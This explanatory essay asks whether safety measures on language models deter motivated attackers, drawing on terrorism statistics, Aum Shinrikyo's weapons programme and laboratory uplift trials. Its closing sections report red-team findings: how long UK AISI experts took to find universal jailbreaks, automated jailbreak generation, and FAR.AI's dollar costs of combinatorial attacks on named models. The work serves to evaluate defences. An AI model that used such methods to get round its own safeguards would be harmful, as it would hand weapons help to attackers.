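# Do safety measures on language models deter highly motivated bad actors?

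## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions, writes text and software, and increasingly carries out whole tasks in response to written instructions. The abilities that help a chemistry student or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to poison people or break into a hospital's computers, so the companies that sell access to these models try to keep them from assisting with serious harm. Critics have long argued that the worst misuse will come from the people most determined to cause harm, and that those people will find a way around any safeguard a company puts in place.

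The argument contains several separate claims about different kinds of people, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Safeguards on a hosted model and on a downloaded one

Most people use a language model as a hosted service. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send it text over the internet and get text back. A safeguard, as the term is used here, is any measure the developer uses to keep the service from helping people cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, as only technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The broader definition used here includes bans and identity checks because they also affect whether an attacker gets help.

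One safeguard is built into the model through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to train the model to decline requests the raters think it should decline. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to refuse those attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests in a field.

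The developer can place filters around the model, which are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block what they classify as dangerous. Monitoring is slower but draws on more evidence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that an analyst reviewing an account with hundreds of queries has far more to go on than a filter judging one query at a time. If the analyst finds misuse, the company can ban the account or go to the police. The company can also check a user's identity before granting access or deciding how closely to monitor them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to assessing malicious use, gives the example of monitoring verified users differently from suspicious ones.

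Developers layer these measures so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this defence-in-depth and illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections that year because the companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layered systems as increasingly common but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

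Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Of the safeguards above, only the refusal training is part of the download. The filters, logs and accounts run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them unless a company hosting it builds its own. Users can also remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot patch or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that a person running a copy with its refusal training removed on private hardware needs no account and faces no logging, no content filtering and no provider who could cut off access.

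Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this holds up better in open-weight models than measures added later, though they judge the protections for such models immature. It is also hard to learn what developers have tried. A review of their documentation in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found almost nothing about resistance to tampering or tests of it.

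### What "motivated" runs together

A threat population is a group of potential attackers with similar motives, skills and resources. These populations range roughly from casual users to states, with novices who have serious intent, ordinary criminals and skilled groups in between. A novice is someone with a small budget and little or no training in the relevant field. As Goldstein and Sastry observe, the likelihood of misuse depends on both the model and the attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which outsiders find hard to determine.

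People who talk of "highly motivated" attackers tend to merge motive, skill and resources. Strength of motive is best understood as the most time, money or risk a person will accept before giving up. Skill is what the person can already do, and resources are the money, equipment and helpers within reach. Someone prepared to die in an attack is highly motivated but may never have worked in a laboratory or learned to keep a cell culture alive. An extortion gang may have both skill and money and still drop a method once it costs more than it earns. A professional virologist has the skill and the laboratory but almost never wants to hurt anyone.

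A "highly motivated" bad actor may lack skill and other resources, though the phrase can suggest someone who has them. This matters for the argument about safeguards because getting past a safeguard can take skill, so a desperate novice may find it harder than a half-interested expert does.

A similar assumption appears in the objection that anyone "sufficiently motivated" could find dangerous information with a search engine. Hadley replies that people who say this imagine a single paragraph that enables someone to build a device they couldn't build before. He expects the help to come in smaller pieces, such as a corrected misunderstanding or steady encouragement over a long exchange. If he is right, uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of causing harm compared with the means already available, depends on what that person was missing and not only on their motive.

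The possible results of a safeguard need separating too:

- An attacker is *stopped* if he keeps trying and never gets the help.
- He is *deterred* if he gives up or never starts. He may expect to fail, which is deterrence by denial, or he may fear the consequences of discovery, which is deterrence by punishment.
- He is *delayed* if he gets the help later than he would have. The time is worth something if defenders use it.
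- He is *caught* if someone identifies him, and that can happen after he has received every answer he asked for.

A blocked attacker may also move to another tool, target or method, which is called displacement. The company that blocked him cannot easily tell displacement from deterrence, because activity on the account stops in both cases.

### The argument in numbered premises

With the terms apart, the argument looks like this.

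1. The worst harms come mostly from strongly motivated actors.
2. Such actors will pay a high cost to get help.
3. The cost of getting past safeguards, or of going elsewhere, is lower than that.

Therefore safeguards do little against the worst harms.

Let *w* be the most an attacker will pay, *e* the cost of evading the safeguards on a given model, and *a* the cost of the best alternative, whether another model, a textbook or a hired expert. If the alternative is as good, the attacker goes without help only when *w* is smaller than both *e* and *a*:

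*w* < min(*e*, *a*)

The most persuasive version of the argument is that *w* is high (premise 2) and the smaller of *e* and *a* is below it (premise 3). If a developer makes its own safeguards harder to evade, *e* rises but *a* doesn't. Once *e* exceeds *a*, further effort by the developer only sends this attacker to the alternative.

Two parts of the argument are weaker than they look. First, both costs vary with the attacker, and *e* may be out of reach for people who lack the skill and cannot hire someone who has it, however determined they are. Second, the alternative may be a weaker model, and if it gets the hard step wrong, the safeguard has still hindered the attacker.

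The premises need different kinds of evidence. Goldstein and Sastry distinguish evidence about whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does so compared with other means, and whether people use it that way. Testing Premise 1 requires the historical record of who has attempted mass harm and what held them back, as well as some measurement of uplift for each population. Measuring uplift requires comparing the system with other means. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry recount, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the researchers had not checked whether a search engine would have worked as well. Later studies that did make the comparison had less clear-cut results.

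Experts can also worry about the wrong group. According to the same paper, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat instead came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

Premise 2 is the hardest to test, because researchers cannot ethically give a model to people planning a massacre and make it harder to misuse until they quit. The evidence has to come from the record of real attackers, including how long they persisted, what they spent, and where they gave up. That record is skewed toward persistent attackers, because people who lose interest after one refusal rarely end up in court.

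For premise 3, researchers can measure how much time and money testers need to defeat a safeguard, and how far models without safeguards trail models with them. Both figures change with new releases, and the time and money an expert tester needs are a poor guide to what a novice would need.

### The essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar

The clearest published version of the argument is *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar, which appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil on 1 December 2023. They were responding to commentators who cited the ease of jailbreaking chatbots as a reason for drastic steps such as a pause in AI development. They used "model alignment" to mean methods that modify the model itself, especially RLHF.

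They begin with what RLHF achieved. Earlier models tended to repeat offensive stereotypes from their training data to users who had not asked for them. This, more than any lack of ability, had kept companies from offering the models as consumer products. RLHF largely solved that problem, though users could still get such output by deliberately jailbreaking a chatbot.

The essay is mainly cited for its claim that alignment is pointless against adversaries "who can write code or have even a small budget". It considers two sorts of attacker. A government that wants to find unknown software flaws does not need ChatGPT, since it can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group cannot train one, but with a little money it can pay somebody to strip the alignment from an open model. The essay adds that banning new open models would not help, because those already released were good enough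 for scams and disinformation.

The authors' third subject is casual adversaries, such as a teenager who uses a chatbot to generate dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Such people use products because they have neither the time nor the expertise to install a model and tinker with it. The maker of a product has other chances to intervene, for instance by scanning for known attacks and blocking the offending accounts. Alignment is one of several defences here, and is useful despite its weaknesses. The authors compare it with content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage. They consider software security, where one failure can be catastrophic, the wrong comparison for an ordinary chatbot.

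The essay excludes filtering of inputs or outputs by a different model, a limit that people citing it can easily miss. Its case against alignment is therefore a case against refusal training, which is only one part of the layered systems developers now run. How much this weakens the conclusion depends on the attacker. Someone content with an open model stripped of its refusal training never encounters the filters on a hosted one, so the argument still holds for scams. A government with its own model doesn't encounter them either. The essay largely leaves out attackers who need the abilities of the best hosted models and cannot build an equivalent. That group may have looked small in 2023, but whether it is small now depends on how quickly open models catch up with the best hosted ones.

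In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious page, which the model does not have access to. To be sure of refusing phishing requests, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, they argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are about bioengineering in general. If so, an attacker who divides a project into innocent-looking parts may not need to defeat any safeguards, and the effort of evasion in premise 3 falls to almost nothing.

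They allow for exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. They also concede, against their broad conclusion, that the developer of a closed model can look back through queries to identify misuse, and that the risk of suspension or prosecution "might exert a deterrent effect on threat actors". They had no reliable evidence on how well this worked, because developers disclosed so little. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of the essay but objects that its thesis is too general. It argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that one has to work out which.

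The two authors have since made the same argument in softer terms. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, says that alignment is inherently brittle and that this probably can't be fixed, but credits alignment with adding "friction against casual threat actors". They think the main defences belong at the later points an attack must pass through, for example by scanning email for phishing or screening orders for biological materials.

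Their latest statement, from May 2026, is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It concerns government restrictions on access more than safeguards as such. They write that open-weight models and wide access to commercial ones keep publicly available abilities at most a few months behind the frontier, so restriction can delay access only that long. They think governments should put their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, which is a weaker position than "pointless". An obstacle that lasts a few months only delays people, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders get done in the meantime.

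### The counterclaim about the margin

The main reply to the argument is that one more obstacle changes the behaviour of people who were already close to giving up, which can reduce harm even if it affects no one else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people want help with an attack, that 950 of them would drop the idea after a wasted afternoon, and that 50 would keep at it for months. A safeguard that adds a week of work turns away the 950. The expected harm from a population is *n* × *s*(*c*) × *h*, where *n* is its size, *s*(*c*) is the share who carry on when getting help takes effort *c*, and *h* is the average expected harm from each person who carries on. This reply depends on *s* falling noticeably as *c* rises in at least one population where *h* is large. Defenders of the original argument can accept the arithmetic and answer that the 950 would never have managed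 anything terrible. So the dispute is partly about how many people give up at a given level of effort, and partly about whether those who give up easily include anyone who could have done great damage with help, the obvious candidate being a novice whose intention is serious but wavering.

Economists of crime use the similar phrase "marginal deterrence" to mean giving a person already set on breaking the law a reason to prefer the lesser crime. George Stigler, in a 1970 article on the optimum enforcement of laws, applied it to penalties that rise with the gravity of the offence. If robbery and murder carried the same sentence, a robber would face no extra punishment for killing the witness. In the dispute over safeguards, the choice at the margin is instead between trying and giving up, and it depends on how hard it is to get help.

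## Which actors could cause the worst harm, and what a language model adds

The argument's first premise is that the worst harms come mostly from strongly motivated people. Records of terrorism allow a partial test because they list thousands of attacks and how many people each one killed. But they contain almost nothing about the attackers' state of mind, so anyone using them has to infer how motivated the attackers were from their conduct, such as years of planning or a willingness to die.

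### How deaths from terrorism are distributed

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. The database treats an attack on one target in one city on one day as a single event, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three. It contains 9,101 events that killed at least one person. These events killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on 11 September, killed 2,749.

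These numbers have a heavy tail, which means that values far above the average turn up often enough to matter. Human height has a thin tail. If height had a heavy one like this with the same average, Clauset and colleagues calculate, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. For attacks that killed twelve or more people, they found that frequency follows a power law:

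*P*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−*α*)

Here *x* is the number of deaths and *α* is an exponent, estimated from the data as 2.38 with a standard error of 0.06. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2.38, the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−1.38), so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times as rare.

Multiplying the published average by the number of attacks gives a rough total of 39,600 deaths, 7% of them from the New York attack alone. The 547 attacks in the tail are 6% of all attacks, but on the fitted curve they would account for nearly 60% of the deaths. A measure that stopped every smaller attack would therefore prevent about 40% of the deaths. That is less than half, but still a large share for attackers whom the argument about motivated actors tends to dismiss.

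It is much less certain that the pattern extends to attacks larger than any yet seen. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) took a later version of the database with 13,274 deadly events, removed the largest, and repeatedly refitted the tail to random resamples of the rest. They estimated an 11 to 35% chance, depending on the curve, of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September between 1968 and 2007, so an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal distribution as an alternative to the power law, but the later analysis could not rule it out. The two curves nearly coincide over the observed range and diverge beyond it. In an *Editorial* for the journal that published the estimate, Paddock (2013) reports that discussants also questioned how it modelled rare events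 and whether attacks are independent of one another. An attack that killed a million people would be several hundred times deadlier than anything in the data, so no curve fitted to the data can reliably estimate its probability.

Two findings in the 2007 paper do bear on motive. The first is that explosive suicide attacks, in which the attacker is willing to die, killed or injured 41 people on average, compared with 14 for other explosive attacks. Motive may not explain the whole difference, because a bomber who walks into a crowd also delivers the bomb more accurately.

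The second is a explanation that Clauset and colleagues offer for the power law, which they call a toy model. Suppose the potential severity of a plot grows exponentially with planning, at a rate *g*, while the chance that the plotters are neither arrested nor change their minds shrinks exponentially, at a rate *d*. The severity of the attacks that happen then follows a power law with exponent 1 + *d*/*g*. If states are slightly ahead of the plotters, so that *d* is slightly larger than *g*, the exponent is slightly above 2, close to what the data show. The paper contrasts the attacks of 11 September, in preparation since 1996, with the attempted bombings in London on 21 July 2005, a hurried imitation of the bombings two weeks before, in which none of the main charges went off.

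On this model, the deadliest attackers are the ones who kept going longest without getting caught, which supports the first premise. Help with planning could also matter. If a tool raised *g* by a fifth and left *d* unchanged, the exponent would drop from 2.38 to 2.15, and attacks that killed more than 1,200 people would become nearly three times as common among attacks in the tail. Nobody has measured *g* or *d*, so this only illustrates how sensitive the top of the distribution could be.

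War is also deadlier than terrorism. Clauset and colleagues cite a power-law exponent of 1.80 for wars, a much heavier tail than terrorism's, meaning that extremely deadly events make up a larger share of wars than of terrorist attacks. States are by far the most capable actors, but they have territory and leaders to lose, and many have experts who would need little from a commercial chatbot. The dispute over safeguards is mostly about smaller actors who lack some of a state's capabilities.

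### Motive and ability

The best-known account of why such people might become more dangerous comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He observes that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and suggests that the two "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't do much more than carry out a shooting.

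Amodei names two exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could guide the loner through the work step by step, as a patient technician helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have the virologist's ability but none of the reasons that restrain the virologist from using it.

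| | Little relevant skill | Considerable relevant skill |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or no motive | Casual users; a teenager asking out of curiosity | Nearly all professional virologists and security researchers |
| Strong motive | A disturbed loner; a novice with serious intent | Kaczynski and Ivins; skilled terrorist groups and state-backed teams |

The most motivated people are in the bottom row, and the most capable are in the right-hand column. Only people in the bottom-right cell are both, and so far few of them have been outside governments. Amodei argues that AI moves people into that cell from the one to its left.

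Research on terrorists seems to contradict Amodei, since many of them are fairly well educated. He answers in a footnote that this is to be expected if only well-educated people can carry out difficult attacks. As an invented example, suppose a thousand people want to commit mass murder by a method that requires a doctorate, and ten of them have one. Every successful attacker will have a doctorate, so a researcher who studied only successful attackers would conclude that education and murderous intent go together, even though 99% of the people with that intent have no doctorate.

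Amodei cites no study that measured the correlation between motive and ability across the whole population, and it's hard to see how anyone could conduct one. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that measurement. If *M* people are strongly motivated and a share *q* of them is able, *M* × *q* people could carry out an attack. A tool that raises *q* raises that number whether motive and ability are negatively correlated or uncorrelated. If the correlation is negative, *q* starts out smaller, so the same absolute rise is proportionally larger.

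The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that disturbed people might not use a model's help to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. It would also take months of work even with a model's guidance, and most such people may not have the patience. Amodei adds that mass murder follows fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and he knows of no technological change behind the shift. He still considers all this weak protection, because fashions change, some ideologically driven terrorists will put in years of work, and one person with a rare motive is enough. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible.

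A loner who lacks the patience for months of guided laboratory work probably also won't spend weeks getting around a model's safeguards. The ideological terrorists Amodei describes are a harder case, and one such group has left a detailed record.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and grew into a cult. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should hasten it. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. He relies largely on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led that study, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row. Bleek worked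 on the early stages of the study.

The cult had both motive and money. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. In the early 1990s the cult released what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo on several occasions. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

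Bleek describes a failure with several causes, any of which could have been enough. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous agent, and if it had, it would likely have failed at later steps. Its staff lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The cult also managed the work badly, a problem that more information would not necessarily have fixed. Its leaders had short attention spans and were drawn to science-fiction ideas such as guns that would atomise people and miles-wide mirrors in space. When animal tests showed that one product had no effect, the cult used it anyway.

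The group had more success with chemical weapons, which it worked on alongside biological ones and eventually instead of them. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Amodei gives fourteen dead and hundreds injured, and Clauset and colleagues think the figure of about 5,000 casualties in their own database is too high. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that the chemical programme did better because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

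Aum kept trying through years of failure, but fear of the police changed what it did at least twice. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because a purchase could lead investigators back to it, and so had to rely on worse sources. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. The threat of punishment thus delayed a group willing to kill thousands and pushed it towards a method that didn't work.

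It is harder to judge how a modern language model would have changed the outcome. Competent advice might have helped the group catch some of its mistakes, but a model could not have supplied people with hands-on experience or made Asahara listen to bad news. Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept.

### The preference for familiar weapons

Most violent groups never attempt an attack with chemical or biological weapons. In the database that Clauset and colleagues used, explosives and firearms account for 87% of the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured anyone, while chemical and biological weapons account for 19, or 0.2%. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, but no such attack happened in that time.

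*Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, points out that the usual records of attacks miss plots that came to nothing, so they understate how many groups have tried. It cites a database with 517 cases of pursuit and 224 of use between 1990 and 2017. That is still only about 18 cases of pursuit a year worldwide, and the four categories include much that could never have killed on a large scale.

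How reassuring this is depends on why groups choose guns and bombs. If they choose them because they know them, can aim them and admire others who used them, a model that makes exotic weapons easier to build will change little. But their preference for guns and bombs will weaken as other weapons get easier if they settled for them only because everything else was too difficult. Aum fits this second explanation, since it wanted biological weapons and turned to sarin when they failed. Bleek writes, however, that Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a ruse to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

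Critics of the lone-actor scenario have also questioned what AI adds to it. Amodei replies to the objection about search engines that they never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how. Critics later objected that models offered theory but could not guide anyone all the way to a weapon. Amodei answers that by the middle of 2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is a company's assessment of its own product, but a randomised trial that ran that summer provides an outside check.

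### What novices gained in the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial comes close to measuring the help those filters would have withheld.

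The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the difference to be meaningful, and the result is compatible with the models having helped a good deal or having hindered people.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so there may be no benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the number of successes from six or seven in a hundred to eight or nine. The interval for a typical task includes Amodei's doubling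 but not his tripling.

The models helped participants more with starting tasks than with finishing them. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached every step but one. In cell culture, the most routine of the core tasks, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. On a task that required specific technical choices, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models asked for their materials earlier but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident in them, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

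The trial was too small for what it set out to measure. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The task was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. A real attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial provided. But he could work at night, ask people for help and keep going after eight weeks, which the participants could not do. Because the participants were paid volunteers, the trial measured ability and did not test how long someone determined to kill would persist.

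The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported a much larger effect on a different task. Non-experts with access to models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A Transformer news article, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance, which is 2.7 times as likely.

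Even after that correction, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completion, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as 4.7. The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Language models are good at text tasks such as writing a plan, but carrying out the plan takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

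A better plan should still help in the laboratory. If success required both a good plan and good laboratory skills, and the two were independent, doubling the chance of a good plan would double the chance of success. This did not happen, which suggests that planning was not what held most people back. The internet group had eight weeks to work out a plan from videos and published material, and many of them evidently caught up. On this reading, the models saved time at the start, and both groups then met the same practical obstacles.

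Transformer also reports that UK AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help. They may have succeeded without that help, since more than half of the internet group in the American trial managed cell culture without a model. The best published evidence suggests that models from 2025 help novices modestly in the laboratory and more on written tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

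### What skilled groups may gain

The trial gives some reason to doubt that a model adds most for the person who knows least. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question, while an expert can discard the errors and use the rest. They point to separate demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. Uplift could be small for a complete beginner, larger for someone with partial training who is stuck on particular steps, and small again for a specialist who already knows everything relevant. Aum's scientists would have been in the middle group. Nobody has published a trial that directly compares these groups, because the most informative version would involve training people to do the work.

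In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This too is a developer's judgement of its own model. The system card came out ten months after the newest model in the laboratory trial, so the trial's modest figures do not contradict Anthropic's claim.

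If Anthropic is right, the case that Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made in 2023 needs revision where it concerns capable adversaries. A skilled group that gains significantly from the best hosted model is worse off without access to it, at least until an equivalent model without safeguards appears. But such groups also have the money and expertise to look for ways around the safeguards. If skilled groups benefit too, safeguards have to withstand much more capable opponents than when the main beneficiaries were novices, who were poorly equipped to defeat them.

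## What it costs to get past current safeguards

To get useful help from a model despite its safeguards, an attacker must spend time and money and take risks. Researchers estimate the time or money needed by attacking models themselves and recording how much they use. Published figures range from ten minutes to more than seven hours, and from $24 to more than $14,000. The implications for a real attacker depend on who ran the tests and what they counted as success.

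### Who does the testing, and what counts as success

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's results at UK AISI, Davies (2025) measures how hard safeguards are to get past by the time his testers need, which he calls a "pretty rough metric". The testers are specialists who look for new attacks daily, and by the time of the talk the team had spent two years testing models with most of the leading developers. The measure doesn't account for this experience.

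These testers want a universal jailbreak because a serious project needs many answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this to cyberattacks, where useful help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". This is imprecise, because finding fifty separate jailbreaks takes about fifty times as much effort as finding one. The chance of getting through every exchange without a block does shrink exponentially. If nine in ten exchanges succeed, an attacker will get through fifty in a row about once in 200 tries. A universal jailbreak removes most of that difficulty.

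Expert time, novice time and money are hard to convert into one another. A novice can't replace seven hours of expert work with seventy hours of his own if he doesn't know what to try. Hiring an expert at an assumed $200 an hour would cost only $1,400, but he would have to find one willing to help a stranger get answers about biological weapons, and that expert might go to the police. The dollar figures in published tests usually leave out this difficulty and risk. They are estimates of the cost of running a search with tools that already exist.

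Testers who have a company's permission also don't risk prosecution. The published figures therefore cover time and money but omit that risk, which may matter more to some attackers than either.

### How long UK AISI's experts needed

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

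The time needed to get past safeguards has risen sharply for some systems. UK AISI testers sought help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. Getting past the earlier model's safeguards took ten minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it didn't measure this. It also cautions that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

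The same team found large differences among recent models:

- **Developers.** For biological misuse, some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours, according to Davies.
- **Domains.** One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some filters cover only one subject. Even within a heavily defended subject, UK AISI found malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.
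- **Access.** Open-weight models fell about as quickly as the poorly defended hosted ones. Customers who can train a hosted model further, or use it without some of its filters, may also find it easier to misuse.

A model's capability is a weak predictor of how well it resists attack. UK AISI compared models' resistance in a public competition, where people attacked a range of models, with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The trend was positive, but differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the effort that companies put into them. A developer that makes little effort can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

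Later results suggest that several hours is still enough for a skilled team. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release that July, it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. UK AISI had also announced in February 2026 an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the expert time each new jailbreak takes, though someone has to build the tool first.

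The 2026 results are for cyberattacks, so they don't form a trend with the earlier ten-minute and seven-hour figures, which are for biology.

### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, and built software to combine them. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, along with 500 chosen by one experienced tester. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains (biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

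| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The middle columns show roughly how much skill matters when everyone has the same tools. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46% and 2%. Yet an unskilled attacker with FAR.AI's software would have needed only about 16 random attempts to find a universal jailbreak on Grok. Timm and colleagues say that for people without that software, the dollar figures are useful for comparing models but not as actual prices.

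FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as producing harmful information in every domain. In the full report, $58 is the cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain. The expert found no universal attacks for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The $58 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of getting help with a biological weapon. The announcement's lowest figure, $24, is also a poor guide because it covers only cyber requests on the same model.

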